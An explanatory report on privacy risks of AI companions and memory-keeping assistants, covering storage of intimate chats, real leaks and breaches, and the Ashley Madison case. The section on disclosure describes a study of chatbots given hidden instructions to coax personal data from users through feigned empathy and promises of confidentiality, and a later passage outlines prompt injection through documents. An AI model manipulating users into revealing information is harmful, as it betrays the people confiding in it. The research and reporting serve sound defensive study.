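# Security and privacy risks of AI systems that hold users' intimate memories

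## What a memory-keeping assistant stores and who might get at it

AI companions are chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI. Memory-enabled assistants, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, do more general work but also keep information about a user and bring it into later conversations. Both run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). People tell these products about illnesses, affairs, debts and quarrels with their parents, and the companies that run them may hold that material for months or years. The risks come both from outsiders who can break in and from what companies do with records they hold lawfully.

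### The copies of one confession

Ines, a hypothetical user of a companion app, types that she has started drinking again after six sober years, that her husband does not know, and that her sister Clara, who has bipolar disorder, has been covering for her. A service with all the usual components can store that one message in eight or nine places.

The company's servers save each message a user sends in the chat log, the stored text of past conversations, with an account number and a time. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it, so the app sends the recent conversation from the log with every new message, and the model has no other record of it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) calls the weights parametric memory and the current input contextual memory. It groups logs, user profiles, documents and search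 indices, which are stored outside the model, as external memory, where many of the privacy risks concentrate.

A saved memory is a fact or summary about the user that the system keeps apart from the chat log and feeds to the model later. Ines's might read, "Relapsed in March after six years. Husband unaware." The system may have saved it without her asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. It found that 28% of the memories held personal data as European data protection law (the GDPR) defines it, 52% held something psychological, such as a fear or a wish, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. These shares are approximate, because a language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators on personal data about 74% of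 the time. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting the original chat does not automatically delete the memory.

After a few months Ines's history is too long to send with every message, and the system has to pick from it. Retrieval means looking up stored text relevant to the current message and placing it in the model's input. Many systems do this with embeddings. A separate, smaller model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning, and the company keeps these lists in an index known as a vector database. Passages on similar subjects get lists that point in similar directions. For two lists a and b, a common measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

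cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which comes near 1 for a close match and near 0 for unrelated texts. Suppose Ines writes in June that she dreads a wedding with an open bar. The system computes an embedding for that message, compares it with the ones in her index, and pastes the text of the best few matches into the input, the March confession among them. The confession now sits in plain words inside a conversation in which she never repeated it. The index is sensitive in its own right, because the numbers carry information even without the text. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, describe a line of work, mostly from before 2024, on stopping people from inferring sensitive attributes from embeddings.

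Engineers also back up whole databases in case of failure, and they log events to debug the product and measure how people use it. According to Mireshghallah and Li, Google keeps encrypted backups for up to six months. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Event logs should contain little more than timings and error reports, but developers sometimes log the messages themselves. A DeepSeek database that was open to the internet in January 2025 contained more than a million lines of log entries, including chat history.

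According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers, read a subset of Gemini chats to assess the answers and suggest better ones. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers. This would remove Ines's account details, but the text could still mention a drinking problem, a husband who doesn't know about it and a sister named Clara.

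Chats can also become training material. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specific set of data, in this case users' conversations. The training program takes each token xₜ in a conversation, computes how probable the model made it given the tokens before it, and shifts the weights slightly so as to lower the loss

L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Over several passes through its training data, a model learns general habits of tone and format, but it can also retain specific examples, which researchers call memorisation, and become unusually likely to produce a particular sentence. Deleting the chat log afterwards does not change the model's weights. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the terms and privacy policies of six romantic AI platforms and found that only three gave users any way to refuse training on their content.

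Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation, so developers often leave the model unchanged and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of added weights. If one layer of the model is a d × d grid of numbers W, the adapter adds two thin grids, B (d × r) and A (r × d), and the layer then computes with W + BA. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. This makes it practical for a company to train a separate adapter for each user. Ines's would be a file of some megabytes trained only on her conversations, and anyone who obtained it along with the base model could combine the two and question the result.

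Her phone also holds copies: recent messages in the app's local storage, notification previews on the lock screen, screenshots, and whatever the phone's backup service uploads. The app's delete button may miss several of these.

### How this differs from a password or a search history

A company that leaks passwords can require users to choose new ones, but Ines cannot replace the fact that she relapsed. A leaked search history cannot be taken back either, but it consists mostly of fragments, and a reader has to guess what they mean, since a nurse or a student might also search for alcohol withdrawal symptoms. The chat log shows in full sentences who was speaking, why and when, and the saved memory summarizes this in two lines.

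She also wrote in a setting that resembles a private conversation. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) describes a clash between the confidentiality people expect of a friend and a third party's ownership of the data. Doctors and lawyers owe their clients legal confidentiality, but Mireshghallah and Li point out that the law has established no such protection for chats with language models, even when people use them for the same purposes.

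The record also grows over time. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 300 regular users, who averaged 461 conversations each over about two years. Details that reveal little on their own, such as a shift pattern, a town or a child's school year, can together identify someone who never gave a name. Much of the record is also about people other than the user. Information about family and friends was the second most common kind of personal data in those histories, just behind locations. These people may never have agreed to the company's terms, and some, like Clara, have no account from which to delete information such as a diagnosis.

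### How much people tell chatbots

Participants in Karnam and colleagues' study used the GDPR right of access to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI, then donated them to the researchers. This method avoids a weakness of earlier collections, whose users had agreed in advance to share their chats, because these participants didn't know when they wrote their messages that researchers would read them. They donated 825,000 turns (each a user message and its reply) from between December 2022 and January 2026. Personal data appeared in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. The share of turns containing personal data was above 35% when users treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. About half of the conversations about health contained personal data, as did more than half of those about mental health.

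The share of participants who revealed something personal also rose over the period, from 60–70% to over 90%. Heavier use could explain part of that rise, since people who send more messages have more chances to disclose. The sample leans towards committed users because everyone in it had at least 100 conversations. GPT-4o did the labelling, with 79% accuracy on personal data in a hand-checked sample, and its categories are broad enough to count a colleague's name in a draft email. The gap between companion turns and the rest matters more here than any single percentage.

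Donated chats show what people volunteer, while Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what a chatbot can draw out on purpose. They built twelve chatbots by combining three open models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3) with four sets of hidden instructions. They then randomly assigned 502 participants to the chatbots. The benign version only chatted. The direct version asked for personal information at every turn, and the user-benefit version answered the person's question before asking. The reciprocal version did the same, but also showed empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, accepted what people said without judgement and assured them of confidentiality. Participants chose their own topics and learned the study's purpose only afterwards. A language model specialised in extracting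 facts then counted the disclosures across 103 categories.

All three malicious versions collected significantly more information than the benign one. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most items, but their users grew suspicious. One said it felt like an interrogation, and several gave invented names. The reciprocal chatbot collected fewer items, but participants trusted it about as much as the benign version, and none reported discomfort with it. By checking some answers against details participants had already given the recruitment site, the researchers confirmed that 40 people had supplied false data. Of these, 82.5% were in the direct and user-benefit groups and 10% were in the reciprocal group. In a separate comparison, only 24% of people who saw an ordinary form asking for the same kind of information filled in anything, while over 90% of those who talked to a malicious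 chatbot disclosed something.

Participants mostly disclosed mild details, most often their age, hobbies and country. Each had only one session with a university's chatbot, so the experiment offers little evidence about what people confess after a year of nightly talk. It is relevant to companion chatbots because its reciprocal instructions called for warmth and acceptance, which are ordinary selling points that designers can build in without malicious intent. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect themselves. Even the experiment's short sessions produced text that was hard to anonymise. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues had their participants' consent to publish anonymised dialogues but withheld them because career dates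 and similar context could identify a person even after all names and addresses were removed.

### Who could reach the copies

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model processes as content but follows as an instruction. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI agents, covers threats from the platform itself, from other people on a shared account, from outsiders who extract memories, and from leaks through connected tools. The table adds to this list and applies it to Ines's confession.

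| Who | Way in | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | A stolen staff password, a software flaw or an open database | Whatever the breached system holds: often chat logs for many users at once, possibly saved memories, the embedding index and backups |
| Stranger with query access | An ordinary account on a product whose model has trained on users' chats | Fragments that the weights have memorised; other users' stored text only if the service fails to keep accounts apart |
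| Sender of a malicious document | A prompt injection in an email, file or web page that the assistant reads | The current conversation, retrieved memories and connected files |
| Partner or family member | The unlocked phone or a shared account | The visible chat log, saved memories and local copies; they can also ask the assistant what it remembers |
| Employee or contractor | The review queue, or tools for support and debugging | Sampled chats, perhaps without account details; full records where internal permissions are loose |
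| Company | Its own servers | Every copy on those servers, including training data and adapters |
| Buyer | Purchase of the company or its assets | The records that come with the sale; Zhan, Xu and colleagues found that Nomi's terms allow the use of user content in a sale or transfer |
| Court | A subpoena or an order to preserve evidence | Any record the company can produce, including chats users tried to delete if an order stops the deletion |

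A hacker who steals thousands of strangers' confessions has to work out which are worth money. Ines's husband would get only one, but he would need no technical skill and would know exactly what it meant. The sender of a malicious document needs the assistant to have three capabilities at once, which Mireshghallah and Li list as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant that reads email, searches its memories and can send messages has all three. Connected tools can also expose a memory without an attacker, for instance when the assistant puts a remembered detail into an email it drafts.

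### Where researchers have looked

Academic work covers these routes unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li gathered 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 sort them by the kind of incident each could help find or prevent. Of these papers, 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data from a model, and 43.6% with direct leakage of chats, through a compromised provider or through consent that users did not understand. Another 5.8% covered inferring personal attributes from innocuous text or photos. Only 2.0% covered leaks through retrieved documents, agents and prompt injection, and 0.2% covered gathering scattered public facts about a person.

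They argue that researchers have fixated on verbatim memorisation while the more pressing harms lie elsewhere. They cite incidents in which no model recited its training data, including open databases, a share button that made more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok searchable, and a 2025 court order that required OpenAI to preserve chats its users had deleted.

Mireshghallah and Li stand by the complaint even though 43.6% of the papers are nominally about chats. They say most of those papers study ways to avoid central collection, such as computing on encrypted text or training across many devices without pooling the raw data. Companies do collect chats centrally and will probably continue to, so this research does little to address consent and legal demands.

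A count of papers is still weak evidence that research effort is misplaced. Securing an open database takes a competent administrator more than new research, so a few papers about it may be enough. The eight conferences also exclude law journals and the main venues for human–computer interaction, where work on consent and subpoenas is more likely to appear. Part of the sample also predates chatbots with memories. The complaint is strongest for the 2.0%, because better administration will not solve the technical problem of an assistant that reads strangers' documents with a user's history in its input.

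Mireshghallah and Li consider the danger of memorisation overrated for pretraining, the first and largest round of training on text from the web, where most sentences appear only a few times. They consider it real for fine-tuning, because the model trains repeatedly on a small set of data. Fine-tuning is also commonly the stage when users' own conversations enter the training data.

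## How companion and chatbot apps have leaked conversations

The best-documented leaks of chatbot conversations came from ordinary storage systems outside the model: databases, message queues, file stores and web pages that users created by pressing a share button. In most of these cases, a researcher found the data exposed and told the company, but in a few, someone stole the data and passed it on.

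### Servers that answer anyone

When Ines sends a message, her app contacts the company's server, which should check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may read the record requested (authorisation). The server relies on databases, log stores and other machines that users never contact directly. Developers often put these on a private network that only their own programs can reach, and don't require a password. If an engineer later gives one of these machines a public internet address, perhaps to debug a fault from home, it will respond to requests from anyone. Keeping the address unpublished offers little protection, because the older form of internet address, still in wide use, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a scanning program can try them all in under an hour.

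Imagime Interactive, a Hong Kong developer, left open a server that ran Kafka, a message broker. A broker takes in messages from one program and distributes them to others, so a chat server, a content filter and a billing system can all work from the same stream. Unless the operator configures a password, any program that connects to Kafka can subscribe to a stream. Kafka also keeps messages for a week by default, so a new subscriber can read recent messages as well as new ones.

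Researchers at the security news site Cybernews found the broker on 28 August 2025, according to teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. It carried live conversations from two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) puts the total at 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 people, along with records of their purchases. The stream contained no names or email addresses, but it included device identifiers and IP addresses, which identify an internet connection. An attacker could match these against data from earlier breaches. The messages alone could also identify people, as Ines's would.

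heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* dates the exposure from the end of August to mid-September, which means that the broker stayed open for about two weeks after Cybernews found it. It may also have been open earlier, since the starting date matches the discovery. Malwarebytes reports no actual misuse, but points out that the researchers may not have been the first to find the broker. Both apps have since disappeared from the app stores. Records can outlast a product or its owner, though: if a court approves the bankruptcy sale of Character.AI, adult users' chat histories will pass to the buyer, as Bradbury (2026) reports in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*.

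Cybernews found another open Kafka system at Unimed, a group of Brazilian healthcare cooperatives. According to TechRadar's *World's largest healthcare cooperative leaks millions of patient-doctor messages*, the researchers could intercept more than 140,000 messages that patients had exchanged with doctors or with Sara, the group's chatbot. They thought, based on the logs, that at least 14 million messages might have passed through the system.

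Even a few days of leaked logs can expose a much longer chat history. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* describes an open server belonging to Vyro AI, a maker of chatbot and image apps, that search engines had indexed months before. Its logs included access tokens, which an app uses in place of a password after a user logs in. Anyone who copied a token could have taken over the account and read its saved chats.

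Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app from the developer Codeway, used Firebase, Google's hosting service for app developers, which lets an app on a phone read the company's database directly. Every installed copy of the app contains the database's address, which a stranger can obtain, so the developer has to protect the data by writing Security Rules. The rule `allow read: if true` lets anyone on the internet read a record. The rule `allow read: if request.auth != null` requires a login, but still lets anyone who creates an account read everyone's records. To limit each user to their own records, the developer has to write something like `allow read: if request.auth.uid == userId`, which compares the user's account ID with the owner's.

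404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the settings of Codeway's AI chat app made it easy for anyone to become an "authenticated" user with access to the app's storage. An independent researcher who goes by Harry found the problem and said he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He downloaded a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users. The files held each user's complete chat history with times, the name they had given the chatbot and the model they had chosen. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly, or for help writing a suicide note.

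Harry alerted Codeway on 20 January 2026, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, and the company reportedly fixed the fault in all its apps within hours. It remains unknown how long the database had been open and whether anyone else copied it. The size of the leak is also uncertain. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* gives 406 million records, citing Firehound, a public registry of leaking apps that grew out of Harry's work. A record need not be a message, so this may not conflict with the figure of 300 million messages, but both figures trace back to Harry's work. Codeway did not respond when Fox News asked for comment.

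Bondu, which makes an AI toy for children, let anyone with a Gmail account log in to its web portal and read children's conversations, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Security researchers found the flaw, and the company fixed it.

File storage can fail in much the same way. Cloud companies rent out online folders called "buckets", and a setting on each one determines whether visitors need credentials. In October 2026 Cybernews reported an open bucket belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives its customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) describes 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Some logs contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed themselves.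 About 26,000 ZIP archives held conversation summaries and attached files.

Some of the 302.ai logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer. The manufacturer's customers may never have heard of 302.ai and would have had no reason to check its security record. The published figures count files, so the number of people affected is unclear. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental. They found no sign that criminals had downloaded anything, and the data went offline after they contacted the company.

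### Data that thieves took and passed on

In September 2024 a hacker copied a database from Muah.ai, a site where users create "uncensored" AI sexual partners. The stolen data included 1.9 million email addresses alongside users' prompts, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024) from the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned. 404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that many of the addresses seemed to be personal accounts containing real names, and that many prompts were attempts to set up role-play of child abuse. The hacker described the site as "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and said it took little time to find a way in.

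Muah.ai had promised its customers encrypted communication, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024). The promise may have been true, but encryption between a phone and a server only protects messages from eavesdroppers on the network. The server normally decrypts each message so that the model can process it. If the company then stores the decrypted text, a thief who gets into the database can read it.

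The theft had consequences not seen after the exposures that researchers found. In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog*, the reporter who broke the story writes that people asked him to share the data or look up particular individuals in it. Deccan Herald's *AI girlfriend site hacked, user fantasies stolen* reports that one social media account claimed extortion attempts had begun.

MyLovely.AI, another AI girlfriend service, had a data breach in April 2026. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that someone posted a 2.1-gigabyte database on a dark web forum. It covered 106,362 registered users and included email addresses, subscription levels, links to explicit images and the exact prompts behind them. Nearly 70,000 of the 113,000 prompts carried a user ID. If the email addresses were listed with the same IDs, anyone with the database could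 easily match them to the prompts. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026) adds that the file contained a small number of Discord and X usernames.

MyLovely.AI's breach involved about a quarter as many people as the Chattee and GiMe exposure but was probably worse for each of them. To identify people from Chattee's stream, an attacker would have had to connect IP addresses and devices to names. MyLovely.AI's file included email addresses, and it circulated among people looking for material to exploit. Malwarebytes told users to expect sextortion and doxxing (the publication of someone's identity or address), though the article reports no victims.

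Have I Been Pwned classes both breaches as sensitive and shows results only to the verified owner of an email address. If Ines had used either site, her husband could not find out by searching for her address there. The restriction doesn't stop anyone who has the stolen file.

### Faults inside the app

A company can secure its database and still expose credentials in its app's code. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) reports on an audit, published in March, of independent companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. One productivity chatbot had an OpenAI access token and a Google Cloud private key written into its code. Anyone who downloaded the app could extract both. Android apps are distributed as compiled code, but free tools called decompilers can turn much of it back into readable form, and text such as a key stays intact.

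The OpenAI token would let a stranger run up charges on the developer's account. The Google key gave access to a project named "invoice_maker", which held the developer's billing systems. Oversecured infers that the key could also expose conversations if the developer stored them in the same project, as is common, but it does not report finding any there.

The audit's other serious finding involved a companion app with several voices. An Android developer can "export" one of an app's screens, called activities, so that other apps on the phone can open it. This app exported a screen that accepted raw HTML, the code of a web page, and displayed it in a built-in browser with scripts enabled. The browser treated the code as though it came from the companion service. A malicious app on the same phone could therefore read the user's chat history, write fake messages in the companion's name or show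 a false login form. The attacker would have to get the malicious app onto the victim's phone, so the flaw is less suited to mass collection than an open database. It could be effective against one chosen person, particularly if the attacker is a partner with access to the phone.

Oversecured also found a companion app with authentication tokens in its code, and several chatbots that did not check web addresses properly and so could send users to an attacker's site. The firm sells automated security scanning for mobile apps, so it has an interest in finding them insecure. It withheld the names of the apps because their developers had not yet fixed the faults. This is normal practice, but it keeps outsiders from checking the findings. The firm's article describes what an attacker could do but gives no evidence that anyone has done it.

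### Shared chats in search results

A share button copies a conversation to a web page with a long, random address. Strangers cannot guess the address, but anyone who has it can open the page without logging in. If a user posts the link in public, a search engine's crawler can follow it and index the page, unless the company has marked such pages off limits to crawlers.

In 2025 search engines indexed shared ChatGPT conversations, as well as the Grok conversations that Mireshghallah and Li cite. ChatGPT had a checkbox that made a shared chat discoverable, and OpenAI withdrew it after personal conversations appeared in search results. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that Reddit users also showed how to find at least 200 shared conversations from Anthropic's Claude on Google.

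Shared conversations can also be collected without a search engine. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* describes a researcher who worked out how several chatbot services load their shared pages, then used a program to generate the addresses and recovered 143,000 conversations. Some contained information an attacker could use, such as access keys for Amazon's cloud service. Obsidian is also a security vendor, and its count includes shared conversations of every kind, most of which may be harmless.

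These users chose to create a link, so nobody broke in, but someone who sends a chat to one friend has not agreed to make it public. Deleting the link stops new visitors from opening the page but does not remove existing copies.

### Why apps built on other companies' models recur

Many of the open databases and leaked keys belong to small developers whose apps are wrappers, which send the user's messages to another company's model and add an interface, a personality and a payment page. Large companies have made these mistakes too. DeepSeek, which builds its own models, also left a database open.

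The model maker supplies the part that requires expertise and capital, so a small team can quickly launch a convincing companion. That team then has to run accounts, databases and backups for a very large number of people. Every fault in Oversecured's audit was in this layer. Chat & Ask AI let users pick models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Codeway stored the conversations, so those three companies' security did not protect them. A user who sees "Claude" or "ChatGPT" on the screen could easily assume that it did. Lack of money is a poor excuse in at least one case. Imagime had taken in more than $1 million from its two apps, and Malwarebytes notes that securing a Kafka broker mostly requires configuration changes.

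Wrappers may also be overrepresented because they are easier for outside researchers to test. One program can check hundreds of these apps for the same Firebase fault, but outsiders have no comparable way to check a large company's internal permissions.

Messages may pass through several more companies on the way to the model. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that many apps send their prompts to a router, a broker that forwards each request to a suitable provider, usually the cheapest. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but each company decrypts it on arrival. HD Moore of the security firm Dragos tested these routes between July and November 2026. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes sending two million prompts that contained fake secrets, such as a working login key for an empty cloud account. Each secret went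 to one provider in one prompt, so any attempt to use it showed that somebody had read that prompt.

Moore found attackers stealing prompts from three hosting providers, none of which knew until he told them. Some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention setting, an instruction not to store the text. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that, in the largest theft, some stolen keys had been in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the thief was copying requests as they came in, which a rule against storage cannot prevent. In other cases, sellers on an open marketplace for model access themselves turned on logging and kept what customers sent.

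Dragos also found that a Chinese laboratory's systems had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked not to be stored or collected. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, identifies the laboratory as MiniMax. The company said that a security system had automatically opened links to scan them for threats, and that it had ended the practice. It also said it had found no evidence that full conversations leaked. Automatic scanning would explain why the links were opened, but not how one of them appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it. MiniMax did not comment on that.

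Dragos, too, sells security services, but its method leaves less room for interpretation than most, because a key that exists in only one prompt cannot leak from anywhere else. The thieves used the cloud keys to break into cloud accounts. They had access to everything else in the prompts, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they wanted confessions. Nor does the experiment show that any companion app used the three providers.

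### Known misuse and the missing breach rate

Public evidence shows that strangers could read the data from Chattee, Chat & Ask AI and 302.ai, and that at least one researcher did. It also shows that someone took data from Muah.ai and MyLovely.AI, and that other people then obtained it or tried to. The exposures involved far more messages than the thefts, but the thefts are much better evidence of harm.

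A researcher's report of no malicious access is weak evidence that none occurred. An outsider can see that a server is open but usually cannot see who else has connected to it. The operator might have connection logs, or might never have turned logging on. Open systems do attract attackers. The security company GreyNoise set up a decoy AI server and logged more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. Those attackers were mostly looking for models they could use, and the figure does not show how often attackers look for chat logs.

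Nobody can calculate a breach rate for chatbot apps, because nobody knows how many leaked in a given period or how many could have. Researchers publish what they happen to find, companies may fix a fault quietly, and a theft can stay secret until the thief posts the file or contacts a reporter. There is also no agreed list of chatbot apps, and even the number of users is uncertain. Chat & Ask AI claimed 50 million, about twice as many as Harry reported in its database.

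The published percentages do not measure how common leaks are among companion and chatbot apps. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that Harry's scanner found the Firebase fault in 103 of 200 iOS apps. In Firehound, 196 of the 198 listed apps exposed data, but a high share is expected in a registry of leaking apps, and heise online notes that its selection criteria are unclear. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) reports that only 2% of 36,769 AI endpoints had an authentication gate, but the researchers, who work for a VPN seller, had counted endpoints already exposed to the internet.

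A survey of apps built with Lovable, a tool that generates software from written descriptions, comes closer to measuring how often apps leak data. According to *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026), researchers examined 159,041 of these apps and found that about 4,000, or roughly 2.5%, leaked private data. The sample was not specific to chatbots, so the rate cannot be applied to companion apps. Researchers doing a similar survey of companion apps would have to choose their sample before anyone knew which apps leaked, and report the apps that didn't leak as well as those that did. They would still miss thefts through stolen staff passwords, because these leave no exposed data for a scanner to find.

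## What the Ashley Madison and Vastaamo leaks did to people

Reports on the thefts from Muah.ai and MyLovely.AI include little about what later happened to the people whose data was stolen. Two older leaks, neither involving AI, are better documented, one through privacy regulators and the other through criminal courts. In 2015 hackers published user account data from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. In 2020 an extortionist threatened patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, with the release of their therapy records.

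### The Ashley Madison breach

Avid Life Media, a Toronto company with about 100 staff, ran Ashley Madison and several smaller dating sites. The privacy commissioners of Canada and Australia investigated the breach together, and their report, *Joint investigation of Ashley Madison* (OAIC, 2016), gives the order of events. The intruder apparently got in with an employee's valid login, and the company believed the intruder had some access to its network for at least several months. On 12 July 2015 technicians noticed unusual behaviour in the database system. The next day a notice appeared on the computers of customer service staff, in which a group calling itself the Impact Team threatened to publish stolen data unless the company closed Ashley Madison and a sister site, Established Men. The group repeated the threat publicly on 19 July. The company refused, and on 18 and 20 August the group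 posted files online with details from about 36 million accounts.

The Impact Team wanted the sites closed and did not ask users for anything. Users had a month's public warning, but closing their accounts then could not remove their data from the copy the hackers already had.

The commissioners sorted the published user data into three main kinds. Profiles contained a username, postal code, date of birth, relationship status and physical description, and sometimes free text under headings such as "My Intimate Desires". Account records contained email addresses, security questions with their answers, and scrambled passwords. Billing records, which existed only for people who had bought something, contained real names, billing addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. None of these three kinds included private messages or photos, but the hackers had erased logs, so the company could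 not establish everything they took. It warned customers that the hackers might also have their messages and photos.

Avid Life Media had encrypted real names, addresses and purchase details in its own systems, but they leaked anyway. The commissioners concluded from the format of the billing records that the hackers had probably taken them from a payment processor, possibly by using the company's login there.

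Ashley Madison's front page had advertised a "100% discreet service" and displayed a medal for a "Trusted Security Award". The FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never received such an award, had no written security policy, and had failed to notice several intrusions into its network between November 2014 and June 2015. The company settled, so no court tested these claims at trial. The order set a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended most of it once the company paid $828,500 to the FTC. The company paid the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia, bringing the total to less than five cents per exposed account.

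### Paying to be deleted

Users who wanted to leave Ashley Madison could hide their profiles for free, but the company then kept their data indefinitely. They could instead buy a "Full Delete" for $19, which the company promised would remove their profile, photos, messages, usage history and personally identifiable information from the site.

When customers paid for deletion, Ashley Madison took their profiles off the site within about two days, but according to the OAIC it kept the information for another 12 months. Customers did not learn that the company would keep some of their data until they received a confirmation after paying. Because of an error, the company did not delete their photos even after the 12 months. According to the FTC, the company sometimes failed to remove profiles at all. The files that the Impact Team published therefore included data about people who had paid to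 have it deleted.

US customers spent $2,388,566 on Ashley Madison's Full Delete between December 2012 and December 2015, according to *Cheaters Never Win*, a summary of the FTC case by the law firm Vorys. At $19 each, that is 125,714 purchases. This figure doesn't measure how many people were exposed, because it covers months after the leak and excludes customers in other countries.

Ashley Madison needed evidence to answer customers who disputed card charges by telling their bank they had never used the site. The commissioners accepted this as a reason to keep records for a limited time. About 98% of such disputes came within six months of the purchase, and the company later cut its retention period from twelve months to six. The commissioners rejected the indefinite storage of hidden profiles. Of the users who reactivated an account, 99.9% did so within 29 days, so the company had little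 use for the data after that. The commissioners also found that the company broke Canadian law by charging for deletion without telling people about the fee when they signed up.

Evidence that would convince a bank that someone had used Ashley Madison would also convince a spouse. The fee for deleting an account may have made matters worse for people who had used only the free features, because paying it by card could create their first billing record, with a real name and address. Deleting information from a current AI assistant can also leave copies behind, though for different reasons.

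### How a login token gave away the passwords

A well-run site stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they type and checks that it matches the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and compare the result with the stolen hashes. How many passwords the thief recovers depends on how predictable they are and how long each guess takes.

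Ashley Madison's developers used bcrypt, a hash function designed to be slow. They set its cost factor to 12, which makes it repeat its main calculation 4,096 (2¹²) times for every guess. Silicon Republic reports that the security company Avast's hardware could test about 50 guesses a second with bcrypt, compared with 8.5 billion with MD5, an older function. At those speeds, one second's worth of MD5 guesses would take more than five years with bcrypt. Sophos reports that a blogger who attacked the bcrypt hashes directly recovered only 4,000 passwords in a week.

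The database also contained a login token for each account, which the site seems to have used to log people in automatically. A group of password crackers called CynoSure Prime looked in the leaked source code to see how the site made these tokens. Baker (2015), in *millions of Ashley Madison bcrypt hashes cracked efficiently*, reposted the group's explanation to a cryptography mailing list. For accounts created before 14 June 2012, the formula was

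token = MD5(lowercase(username) + "::" + lowercase(password)).

On that date a developer changed the formula to use the bcrypt hash instead of the password. This fixed the problem for new accounts, but many older accounts still had their old tokens in 2015. The code that ran when users changed their details once had a similar flaw. It also mixed in the user's email address and a fixed string, but the crackers could read the address in the database and the string in the source code.

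CynoSure Prime combined a username from the database with a guessed password, ran MD5 on the combination and compared the result with the stored token. A match revealed the password in lowercase. The group then tested each possible capitalization against the bcrypt hash. A password with six letters has 2⁶ = 64 variants, which take little more than a second to test even at 50 guesses a second. According to TechSpot, about 90% of users had not mixed capital and lowercase letters anyway.

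The group found more than 2.6 million passwords in a few hours on one computer and 11.2 million in about ten days. When Fortune (2015) asked, the group had confirmed 11,542,930 passwords and had 3,720,051 tokens left, so it had solved about three quarters of the weak tokens. Bcrypt was a sound choice, but the developers had also stored the same secret in a weaker form. A companion service would repeat their mistake if it encrypted its chat logs carefully but left its saved memories or embeddings in a less protected database.

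The passwords also put people's other accounts at risk, because many people reuse passwords. Anyone who used their Ashley Madison password for email could have lost control of their mailbox.

### What happened to the people on the list

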